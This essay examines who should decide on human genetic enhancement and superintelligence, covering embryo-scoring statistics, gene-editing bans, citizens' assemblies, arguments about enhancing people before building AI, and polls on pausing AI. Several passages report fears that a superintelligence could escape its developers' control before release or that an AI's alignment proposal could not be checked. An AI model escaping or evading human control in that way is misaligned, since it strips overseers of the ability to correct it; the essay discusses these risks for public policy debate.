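# Public deliberation over human enhancement and superintelligence

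## Two technologies and what public deliberation means

Human genetic enhancement means selecting or changing genes to raise a trait such as intelligence or health above what a person would otherwise have, rather than to treat a disease. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Companies already sell a weak, early form of genetic enhancement. Superintelligence does not yet exist, but AI developers aim to build it and their critics fear it. Either technology could change what people are or end human control of events, and philosophers, legislators and campaigners disagree about who should decide on them. Much of that disagreement concerns public deliberation, which is discussion in which people learn about a question, hear opposing reasons and weigh them before judging. Some would limit public deliberation to the rules for particular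 uses, while others would extend it to strategic questions about whether, how fast and in what order to develop technologies.

### Choosing and changing genes

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often yields several embryos. In embryo selection, a laboratory reads the DNA of each embryo and the parents choose which one to implant. The procedure does not alter the DNA. This general kind of testing is old and reliable where a condition has one known cause. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the examples of an extra chromosome 21 and the mutation that causes sickle cell anaemia.

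Thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence very slightly, so companies combine their effects into a polygenic score. Researchers estimate a small weight for each variant using DNA and test results from several hundred thousand people. To score an embryo, a company multiplies the number of copies the embryo has of each variant (none, one or two) by that variant's weight, then adds up the results. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, an opinion piece critical of the trade, names four sellers of such scores: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Nucleus charges $30,000 for a package that covers DNA scans of both parents and up to 20 embryos, according to CBS News' *Nucleus Genomics CEO explains how "genetic optimization" tools help parents select traits*.

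In September 2026 Nucleus launched a new set of prediction models and advertised a difference of 14.3 IQ points. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) explains that this is the predicted gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Parents who did no testing would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the gain from choosing is half as large. The figures below, in IQ points, come from Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), and the last column gives an estimate published in *Cell* in 2019.

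| Embryos in the batch | Highest minus lowest (Nucleus) | Highest minus average (Nucleus) | Highest minus average (*Cell*, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8 | about 5 | about 2.5 |
| 10 | 14.3 | about 7 | about 3 |

Both of Nucleus's rows imply a standard deviation of about 4.6 points among the predictions for one couple's embryos. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of two 0.56. A couple with two viable embryos could therefore expect a gain of only about 2.6 points, even if the company's model is right.

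The prediction for any one child is also much less precise than these averages suggest. Between siblings, the score accounts for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability, a correlation of about 0.44. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the person with the higher ability about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

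Comparing siblings also matters because polygenic scores partly capture things other than biology. According to Live Science, this happens because genetically similar people also tend to share regions and social circumstances. Siblings mostly grow up in the same home, so comparing them removes much of this error. The comparison doesn't help people of other ancestries, though, because Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European descent, and scores of this kind work less well outside the population that supplied the data.

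The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the professional body of US fertility doctors, called the screening of embryos with polygenic scores "nascent and unproven", even for disease (ASRM 2025). It says the screening should be limited to supervised research and not yet offered in clinics, but companies are not required to follow its opinion.

Heritable genome editing goes further by changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and afterwards spent three years in prison. Newer tools make more precise changes, and at least two US start-ups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, hope to use them to correct single disease-causing mutations. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin experiments on embryos donated by affected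 families. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, where a long-standing ban stops the Food and Drug Administration from even considering such experiments. Most scientists still think any attempt would be premature. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, a commentary by opponents of the practice, reports that scores of other countries and an international treaty also prohibit the creation of genetically modified children.

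Repairing a mutation that causes cancer is treatment or prevention, not enhancement as defined above. Critics doubt the companies will stop there. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that these firms are really in the business of improving babies. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, denies this.

Raising intelligence by gene editing would require changing many genes at once, which remains a projection. In January 2025 the geneticist Peter Visscher and three colleagues argued in *Nature*, based on mathematical models of disease risk, that editing several genes to influence one outcome would become feasible "in the next three decades". In the same issue Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied that embryo editing for disease is unsafe and unproven. As of late 2026, nobody can engineer a genius, and many countries forbid editing even one gene for reproduction.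 Parents with money can buy a modest statistical advantage, though even that is disputed.

### How close superintelligence is

For superintelligence, there is no product to examine, and the evidence is largely what developers say. In autumn 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that he expected upcoming models to be able to automate AI research and improve themselves, known as recursive self-improvement, and that he warned of a possible loss of human control. He gave no date for superintelligence itself but said that what people do over the next year would have great consequences. A week earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, using the company's Claude system.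 No one had verified the proof when Wang wrote.

Statements like these are weak evidence on timing because the people who make them, although they know the systems best, profit from the belief that the systems are powerful. Some scientists reject the premise. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that there is no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger comes from the people who control the software. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar nonetheless introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist.

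### Why people discuss the two together

People discussed the two technologies together before either had an industry. Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, set out the programme of transhumanism, a movement to overcome human biological limits with technology, and listed both genetic engineering and superintelligent machines among its themes. The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans*, a bioethics briefing from about 2016, treated work on AI as "enhancement by proxy", in which people improve their devices instead of themselves. The communities interested in the two topics also overlap. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss the genetic modification of embryos. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, their venue is a home base for the rationalists, an online community particularly interested in the risks of AI.

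Stronger reasons to consider the two technologies together are that both could be irreversible and both affect people who never agreed to them. An error in an edited embryo can pass to later generations, and people who lost control of a superintelligence might be unable to regain it. Bostrom, who favours enhancement, concedes that the most important interests in reproduction belong to the future child, "who cannot give his or her advance consent". Everyone alive would be in a similar position if a few firms built a superintelligence.

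National rules can only partly control either technology. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to clinics in countries with looser rules, and opponents of an AI pause argue that the United States cannot let China develop superintelligence first. The Hastings Center briefing describes the same pressure among parents, who are not forced to enhance a child but find it hard to abstain once other families do it.

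The last reason, which bears most directly on deliberation, is that both technologies could alter the capacities people use to make decisions. Bostrom borrows the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a value as something a person would want to want if they were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. If that is right, people with greater capacities might recognise values that present people cannot appreciate, and a decision taken now could rule those values out. But people whose descendants or machines have already changed how they judge can no longer assess that change from their original standpoint.

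The parallel has limits. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will reach adulthood in the mid-2040s, and a society that dislikes the results of embryo selection can stop. Selection also only picks among embryos that the couple produced anyway. Irreversibility is therefore a serious worry about heritable editing but a much weaker one about embryo selection, which is already on sale. With self-improving AI, by contrast, people fear that events would move too fast for anyone to correct a mistake.

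### One question, five procedures

Deliberation is easy to confuse with other ways of consulting the public. The question "should embryos be selected for intelligence?" can serve as an example for each.

A pollster would ask a thousand or more people the question and count the answers. This measures what a population currently thinks, usually without preparation, and small changes in the question can change the result a lot. In a Harvard Medical School survey, nearly three-quarters of US adults supported screening embryos for certain conditions, while only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease (*Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*).

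In a referendum, the whole electorate would vote yes or no on a law, which would give the result an authority that no sample of the electorate could have. But voters who would allow selection only if the health service paid for everyone could not express that condition, and no voter would have to listen to the other side first.

A stakeholder consultation would invite written views from organisations with an interest, such as clinics, testing companies, medical societies and disability groups. These organisations know the subject, but each speaks for its own members and within its own remit. For example, in ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), the doctors' committee wrote that nobody should use the technique to select nonmedical traits, but declined to discuss the matter because it lies outside reproductive medicine. An official who relied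 on that statement would know that the committee opposed selecting for intelligence, but would have no argument for that position.

A campaign starts from a conclusion and looks for supporters. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urges Congress to act against embryo selection. Nucleus promoted embryo selection with posters in the New York subway that included the line "IQ is 50% genetic". Both sides gave the public reasons, but neither committed to reconsidering its own position.

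Deliberation on the same question would take days. Participants would hear a statistician explain why a 14-point difference between the extremes of a batch may mean 5 points or fewer for an actual couple. A company founder, a parent who has used the service and a disabled person who objects to it might each give evidence and take questions. Participants would then argue among themselves, and could well conclude that the question needs splitting into whether the state should permit selection, whether it should pay for it and whether companies may advertise it. They need not reach consensus, but they should give a judgement with reasons, including the reasons of those who dissent. Much depends on framing, meaning the organisers' choice of question, assumptions and evidence, and bad framing can steer participants towards a particular answer.

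The procedures can also be combined. A government may put a deliberating group's recommendation to a referendum. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample before and after it deliberates, and often compare it with a control group that does not deliberate.

### Mini-publics and selection by lot

A whole nation cannot deliberate together, so the usual substitute is a mini-public, a small group of lay people who deliberate on a public question. Organisers usually choose the members by lot to mirror a population. A citizens' jury has roughly 12 to 30 members, who hear witnesses over several days and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly often has about 100 members and meets for a week or more in total.

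Selection by lot generally has two stages. Organisers send invitations to many random addresses, and only a small share of the recipients volunteer. The organisers then draw a group of volunteers that matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and sometimes on prior opinion of the topic. Nobody can campaign for a seat, and interest groups cannot send their own delegates.

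The second stage exists because pure chance is unreliable in small groups. If organisers drew 25 people entirely at random, a minority that makes up a tenth of the population would have no member about 7 times in 100; with 100 people this would practically never happen. Quotas correct only for the characteristics that organisers record, and people who give up several weekends to discuss embryos or AI probably differ in other ways from people who decline. A jury's vote also does not forecast a national one. If 25 jurors split 15 to 10, sampling error alone is about 20 percentage points either way, so the jurors' reasons are more useful than the vote count.

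The lottery also cannot select future children or, if it is national, people living in other countries, though both groups would be affected by decisions about these two technologies.

### Four positions

Four positions on who should decide are common. Some people think no one should build such a technology until the public has agreed to it. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, demands this for AI. Others would let scientists, professional bodies and regulators lead, on the grounds that they understand the risks and can consult the public as they see fit. Defenders of individual freedom would let parents make their own choices about enhancement and let developers build AI, with the state intervening only to prevent clear harm. And some people who take the dangers seriously think open debate can itself do damage, by spreading hazardous knowledge or by leading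 people to answer a hard question out of party loyalty.

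## What there is to decide: whether, how fast and in what order

A regulator who sets rules for embryo testing is dealing with a test that already exists. She can decide which diseases clinics may screen for and what companies may claim in advertisements. Strategic questions come before a technology is built, when a society can still decide not to build it, to build it thirty years later, or to build something else first.

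These questions get decided even without public debate. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, opened a round for human self-enhancement, and *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of project ideas, is mostly about genetic methods. Such grants can change which technology arrives first, even if no legislature has discussed it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons and proposes that rival states threaten sabotage to deter each other from rushing to build it. Whether citizens should have a say in such strategy is a separate question.

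### Whether, not how

When He Jiankui announced his gene-edited babies in November 2018, the organisers of a scientific summit that week called for a responsible pathway from the laboratory to the clinic. About six weeks later, Hurlbut (2019) warned in *Nature* that the scientists' response should not pre-empt a broader discussion across society. The article was titled *Human genome editing: ask whether, not how*.

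The two questions lead to different agendas. Suppose a committee considers editing embryos to remove a mutation that causes a fatal disease. If its task is to say how this could proceed, it will want to know how often the editing tool cuts in the wrong place, which mutations justify the risk, how long doctors should follow the children and who should license the clinics. Geneticists and fertility doctors can answer most of these questions. The committee can recommend strict or lax conditions, but rejecting the whole idea would fall outside its task.

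A committee deciding whether to proceed with embryo editing must first find out what the technique is for. Most couples who carry a disease-causing mutation can already have their embryos tested and implant an unaffected one. The committee would therefore ask how many families stand to gain, what else the money could do for them, and how much pressure other parents would feel once editing was normal. Disabled people and religious bodies would have as much to contribute as geneticists, and the committee could answer "no" or "not yet".

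*Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) applies this reasoning to an international commission on heritable editing convened by scientific academies. It calls the commission premature because a single body would set the agenda for countries with very different regulatory cultures. An essay from the Hastings Center likewise argues that the question of social acceptability logically comes before the question of "how".

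*Gene Editing* (2021), an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues for the reverse order because nobody can judge whether editing is acceptable without a model of what responsible use would look like. Information about the risks does matter, since a technique that damages one embryo in ten should be judged differently from one that damages none. But this doesn't settle what a committee's task should be, because its members can study error rates in detail and still keep the power to refuse.

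### How fast

People who agree that a technology should be developed may still disagree about how fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which stands for ordinary ageing and death. He counts only what happens to people who already exist (a "person-affecting" stance) and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In an invented example, if people with 40 years left to live could expect 400 after a success and none after a failure, a gamble with a 90% chance of failure would break even in expected years of life. In many of his models, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

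Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent can reach the opposite conclusion. In a note to the online version, Bostrom says that he set that perspective aside and that it matters for an overall judgement. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

### In what order: the argument for enhancing people first

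Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) addresses the question of order with the principle of differential technological development, which recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies. *Differential technological development* introduces Bostrom's argument that people can influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive, which is his answer to the objection that people will eventually develop anything feasible.

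The principle gives reasons both for and against slowing human enhancement. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the arguments in Bostrom's book, lists cognitive enhancement as one possible path to superintelligence, which is a reason to slow it. The map also lists cognitive enhancement as preparation, because more intelligent people would be better able to work out how to control the machines.

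Some campaigners have since come down firmly in favour. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, make the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. TsviBT (2026), in *New cause area*, put a similar proposal to the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. TsviBT, a writer who spent about a decade on AI safety research, wants more money for reprogenetics, meaning biotechnology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. The argument has three premises:

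1. Present researchers cannot make superintelligence safe, but much more intelligent people could.
2. Governments can delay superintelligence.
3. Enhancement can produce such people before the delay ends.

### Could more intelligent people make AI safe?

The safety problem is alignment, which means building an AI whose goals people would endorse. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable in principle, but they compare today's researchers with alchemists, who felt they knew how to make gold and could not tell that they didn't. Most sciences survive such mistakes because researchers can try again, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody alive to do so. They hope that people one or two steps smarter than Einstein would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to work. They think handing the problem to an AI would be worse, because an AI able to solve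 it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its proposal.

Nothing now on sale comes near the required increase. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above the mean, or 105 IQ points above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Even on Nucleus's figures, choosing the best of ten embryos adds only about 7 points. If every couple did this and the bell curve simply shifted by 7 points, people with an IQ above 145 would become about four times as common, but the seven-deviation level would still occur only once in some 30 billion births. The argument therefore depends on techniques that nobody has yet used to produce a child, such as growing eggs and sperm from stem cells and repeating the selection over several rounds in the laboratory.

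The reversal test, which Bostrom proposed for debates about enhancement, gives a more general reason to expect benefits. TsviBT (2025) applies it to AI in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification). Hardly anyone believes that making people less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so an increase would probably help. TsviBT admits that this is not proof. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that the present level might be special because institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a fast change could leave those institutions unable to regulate dangerous research.

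One reader of the sequel observed that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Pay and personal interests could explain much of this, so it is weak evidence of what such people could achieve if they tried. But it is a reason to doubt that gifted people will turn to the problem unprompted.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, doubts that alignment is the right target. He thinks the main danger comes from the power superintelligence would provide and the dangerous technologies it would make easier to create, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards these capabilities. If he is right, solving alignment could still leave the world in danger.

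### Can governments delay superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect human enhancement to outpace AI development. Making humans smarter, they write, "is not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They want governments to shut down the leading AI companies first, and then to give enhanced researchers years or decades to work. TsviBT argues that people who campaign for a pause, in turn, need a plan for using the time, since a pause that produces no lasting solution only postpones the danger.

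How long a halt could last depends partly on what inspectors can detect. Large training runs need data centres, whose chips and power use are detectable. *HIA and X-risk part 2* contrasts these runs with blue-sky research, which people can do with ordinary computers and conversation. Under a ban on large runs, theorists could keep finding ideas that make superintelligence easier to build, which would make the ban harder to maintain.

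According to Betz, Bostrom's book also contains an argument against delay. On this argument, society will prepare seriously only once it takes superintelligence seriously, which will happen only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early has less technology to build on, so it takes longer and leaves more time to prepare. This was a reason to start in 2014, but it is a poor reason to hurry in 2026, when the effort is already huge and members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence.

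### Would enhancement arrive in time?

A child selected as an embryo in late 2026 will turn 20 in 2047. Riccardo Zucco, who commented on the forum proposal, thinks an enhanced person would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. TsviBT says 15 to 20 years, citing the mathematician John von Neumann, who made significant contributions at about 20.

Those dates assume that strong methods exist today. A participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that such methods might be technically ready in five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion of funding. The first strongly enhanced people would then turn 20 between about 2052 and 2057, with their research still ahead of them. Another participant thinks that doctors would first have to see a lightly modified generation grow up safely, and guesses 50 years in all. The same person expects artificial general intelligence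 (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, in 5 to 20 years, and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that, which would be between 2032 and 2056 if counted from 2026. Strongly enhanced people would reach adulthood before superintelligence only if it arrived near the end of that range and the first participant's guess was right.

An advocate's *FAQ* on reprogenetics and AGI timelines concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. It then argues from probabilities. If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived before, the probability that it is still absent after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The *FAQ* uses yearly chances of 10% and 5%, and the last row below adds a slower forecast.

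| Yearly chance of AGI | Median arrival | No AGI after 20 years | No AGI after 30 years | AGI arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 7 years | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | under 14 years | 36% | 21% | 5% |
| 2% | about 34 years | 67% | 55% | 8% |

The final column gives the claimed benefit of starting now. If early funding made the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, it would prevent catastrophe in exactly the cases where AGI would have arrived between those years. Even on the shortest forecast, this would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is a large benefit. But the calculation assumes that enhanced people are certain to succeed by year 40 and that their work leaves the yearly chance of AGI unchanged. If they had an even chance of success, the benefit would halve.

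Halting AGI development would matter far more than speeding up laboratory work on enhancement. Thirty years without AGI would give the first strongly enhanced generation time to reach roughly adulthood, however high the yearly chance of AGI was afterwards.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The *FAQ* says its author would probably join such an effort if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project, but doubts that a smaller one would be quicker. Nobody knows which intervention would work, adult brains have lost some of their flexibility, and each trial would take months or years. Genetic methods can instead use data from people already alive, but those data include few if any people seven standard deviations above the mean, so predictions at that level are extrapolation.

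Zucco would reverse the order and use a safe superintelligence to develop enhancement. TsviBT replies that researchers are nowhere near solving alignment in time, so the choice between the two plans depends on how hard alignment is for unenhanced people to solve.

### Would enhanced people speed AI up?

Enhanced people could also work for AI companies. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT looks for the best arguments against the proposal and finds several reasons to expect that added intelligence would advance AI capabilities more than safety. The companies offer money and status. Their researchers have working systems to improve and can divide the work among many people. Alignment researchers have few informative experiments, and each must understand most of the known obstacles before making progress. Regulation depends on persuasion and negotiation, which a few brilliant newcomers would speed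 up only a little.

Enhancement might not help even if it sped up alignment and AGI research equally. Suppose that alignment would otherwise take another 60 years and AGI another 20. If enhancement doubles the pace of both, alignment takes 30 years and AGI takes 10. Alignment still comes too late, and the catastrophe happens ten years sooner.

TsviBT's first essay gives several replies to this. Developers can try repeatedly to build a powerful AI, but they must get a safe one right the first time, so safety depends more on foresight. More intelligent AI researchers might grasp the danger and stop. Those who carried on would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly better informed than they were. And if human scientists were curing diseases quickly, companies would have a weaker case for taking risks with AGI, although the *FAQ* says this effect would probably be fairly small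 because many developers want money, power or status.

TsviBT also argues that if society now steers gifted people into dangerous research, correcting this is a hard problem that needs more intelligence. Enhancement would help only if enhanced people chose to work on the correction, which is the point in doubt. There is no direct evidence of what they would choose, because nobody has yet grown up with such an enhancement. But gifted people take jobs in AI development today despite public warnings, which supports the objection.

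### Intelligence without better morals

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that raising intelligence alone is dangerous. According to Fenton's summary in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), they hold that enhancement by genetic engineering or drugs would accelerate science and so give a morally corrupt minority new ways to cause great harm. A few people would be enough, since destruction is easier than protection. If one adult in a million wanted to kill as many people as possible, there would be several thousand of them worldwide, and better science would put the means within reach of more of them. Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral enhancement, which would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice by biological means, is urgent, and that while it remains far off, there is a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement.

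John Harris, another philosopher, objects that this would delay progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese add in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the delay would endanger the development of moral enhancement. Fenton thinks faster science could supply the missing moral enhancement and so reduce the threat. Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that no one can cleanly separate the two aims, because helping a person to flourish intellectually already requires certain moral goods.

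These replies show that waiting has drawbacks, but not whether the benefits of faster science would arrive before a disaster. As for the remedy, moral enhancement, a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014), points out that people with the moral defects in question would have to design the programme. Those who most needed it would also be unlikely to volunteer. But if moral enhancement cannot work, the original worry about intelligence remains.

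Advocates of enhancement before superintelligence have two plans for addressing the fear that enhanced people would seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept that the fear is reasonable, imagine a team of visibly altruistic people whose intelligence rises slowly, inside an institution with good incentives. TsviBT assumes that everyone would have access to enhancement, because restricting it would be impractical and morally fraught. Choosing a team would keep the new abilities away from most bad actors, but somebody has to make the choice, and nobody can tell from an embryo whether the adult will be kind. General access avoids that choice but gives the corrupt minority the same advantage as everyone else.

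### What a public debate on order would need to know

A citizens' assembly on this question would need estimates of how much enhancement could raise intelligence and by when, how long states could enforce a halt on AI, and where enhanced people would probably work. Geneticists can narrow the range for the size of the effect. For the rest, witnesses could offer only ranges and their reasons for them, and members would need to see how much the conclusion changes across those ranges. With no halt, the chance that 30 years pass without AGI is 4% if the yearly chance of AGI is 10%, and 55% if it is 2%, a difference that members could not resolve by reflecting on their values.

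Other disagreements would remain even if forecasts were perfect, and experts have no special authority on them. People who consider only those now alive may accept risks that people who also consider future generations would refuse. Some will think it wrong to create children partly so that they can solve a problem for everyone else, however happy the children turn out to be. People who reject genetic selection for intelligence under any circumstances, including those who regard it as eugenics, would oppose it whatever the forecast.

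Members could also answer the question in parts. Yudkowsky and Soares invite opponents of enhancement to join them in stopping superintelligence and to argue about enhancement afterwards. An assembly could likewise conclude that superintelligence should wait, without deciding what, if anything, should come before it.

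## The view that the public must agree before the technology is built

A government can ignore an assembly that advises it to wait. Some scientists and campaigners want a stronger rule, under which nobody edits the genes of future children or builds a superintelligence until the public has agreed. Prominent groups called for this for genome editing in 2015 and for superintelligence in 2025. Neither group said how to tell whether the public had agreed.

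### "Broad societal consensus" on genome editing

In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held the first International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington. The organising committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee did not object to laboratory research. It called for consensus on each proposed application, so a society could accept repairing a fatal mutation and still refuse editing for intelligence.

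He Jiankui went ahead in 2018 without any such consensus. Earlier that year Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut had argued in *Nature* that the debate kept returning to the questions scientists found easiest to handle. They proposed a global observatory that would collect neglected views and keep an international discussion going.

In *Homo Sapiens 2.0?*, Jamie Metzl gives a more practical reason for involving everyone early. Metzl, who writes on the future of genetics and sees great promise in enhancement, calls for a "species-wide conversation" among its opponents, its enthusiasts and the large majority who don't know that the change has begun. He admits that opponents could use this conversation to undermine work on cures for cancer. But he expects a worse result if a small group, however well-meaning, changes the species without asking, because the backlash would overwhelm the benefits.

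*Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer et al., 2020) makes the most developed case. The political theorist John Dryzek and 24 co-authors, including the geneticist George Church, proposed a global citizens' assembly and gave three reasons for it.

Genome editing has effects across borders, but no elected world parliament exists to make rules for it. Citizen participation would have to provide some of the authority that elections provide within a country. Proponents cite evidence that non-participants trust the citizens in a deliberation more readily than they trust politicians. An early assembly would also reveal objections before clinics and companies had invested in a technique, when a public outcry would do less damage.

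Most people have no settled view of genome editing because it is new and technical. Those who do are often experts, but knowing how a technique works doesn't give anyone the right to make value judgements for everyone else. In an assembly, lay people would learn the science and scientists would learn what the public cares about. On this view, until that happens, it isn't obvious what public need the technology would serve.

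Dryzek and his co-authors want citizens to give governments considered advice on detailed applications of the technology and on whether to pursue it at all. They compare citizens to jurors, who listen to advocates on both sides and, unlike companies or activists, have no case of their own to win.

These are good reasons to ask the public, but they don't show that scientists must wait for the answer. The assembly that Dryzek and colleagues propose could not legislate, and its report, which they call "a first draft of informed global public opinion", would have no standing in international law. A government could agree with all three reasons, convene the assembly, hear it say no and proceed anyway. The 2015 committee's stronger condition needs a further argument, which the campaigners against superintelligence come closer to giving.

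### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". The rest of the text is a short preamble on the risks.

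The prohibition covers the development of superintelligence, whereas the 2015 committee restricted only the clinical use of embryo editing. The restrictions differ because the feared harms could begin at different stages. A laboratory can edit an embryo without starting a pregnancy, but people who fear a loss of control think a superintelligence could escape before its developers decide to release it.

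Future of Life Institute (2025) reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch. By June 2026, the institute's list of open letters gave a total of 134,015. The Statement's own page has shown a lower total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Even the higher figure is about one person in 60,000 worldwide. The signatures show that people with very different politics support the demand, but because the signatories chose to take part, the totals can't be used to estimate what share of the public agrees.

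Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Statement, denies that it is a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". In Hardin's press release for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the demand for scientific consensus but leaves out the demand for public buy-in, under which a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would stay illegal if the public did not want it.

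The institute's next campaign repeated both conditions. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced principles shared by conservative, progressive and civil society groups, which the groups published in March 2026 as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It contains 33 principles, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026), ranging from off-switches to the protection of children. The principle on superintelligence, which Ekō reproduces on its petition page *Say No To Reckless AI*, differs from the Statement in one word. It requires scientists to agree that development "can" be safe, where the Statement has "will". This condition is easier to meet, because a careless company could still mishandle a method that is safe when used carefully. The preamble also attacks an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering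 or replacing humanity itself", which would include some supporters of genetic enhancement.

### What the polls asked

The institute published a poll with each campaign. The poll for the Statement was a national survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The poll for the Declaration appears in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Two independent polls from autumn 2026 are useful for comparison: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Quinnipiac figures on pace below come from El Balad's Arabic-language news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

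| Poll | Sponsor and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025 | The institute; 2,000 US adults, by text message and panel, ±2.2 points | How developers should proceed with "superhuman AI" | 30% never; about 34% only once it is safe and controllable; 16% ambiguous; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Declaration poll, Feb 2026 | The institute; 1,004 likely US voters, online, ±4.7 points | Whether to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | 69% agree; 9% disagree |
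| Quinnipiac, Sept 2026 | Independent; Americans | What to do about the pace of powerful AI | 30% pause to assess safety; 47% slow down to assess safety; 14% keep the pace; 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC, Oct 2026 | Independent; US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

Bryson Gillette first showed respondents a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits", "extreme risks", and many researchers' expectation that AI will rapidly become superhuman once it matches human experts. Two-thirds of respondents said solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and about as many said possible extinction was a good reason not to.

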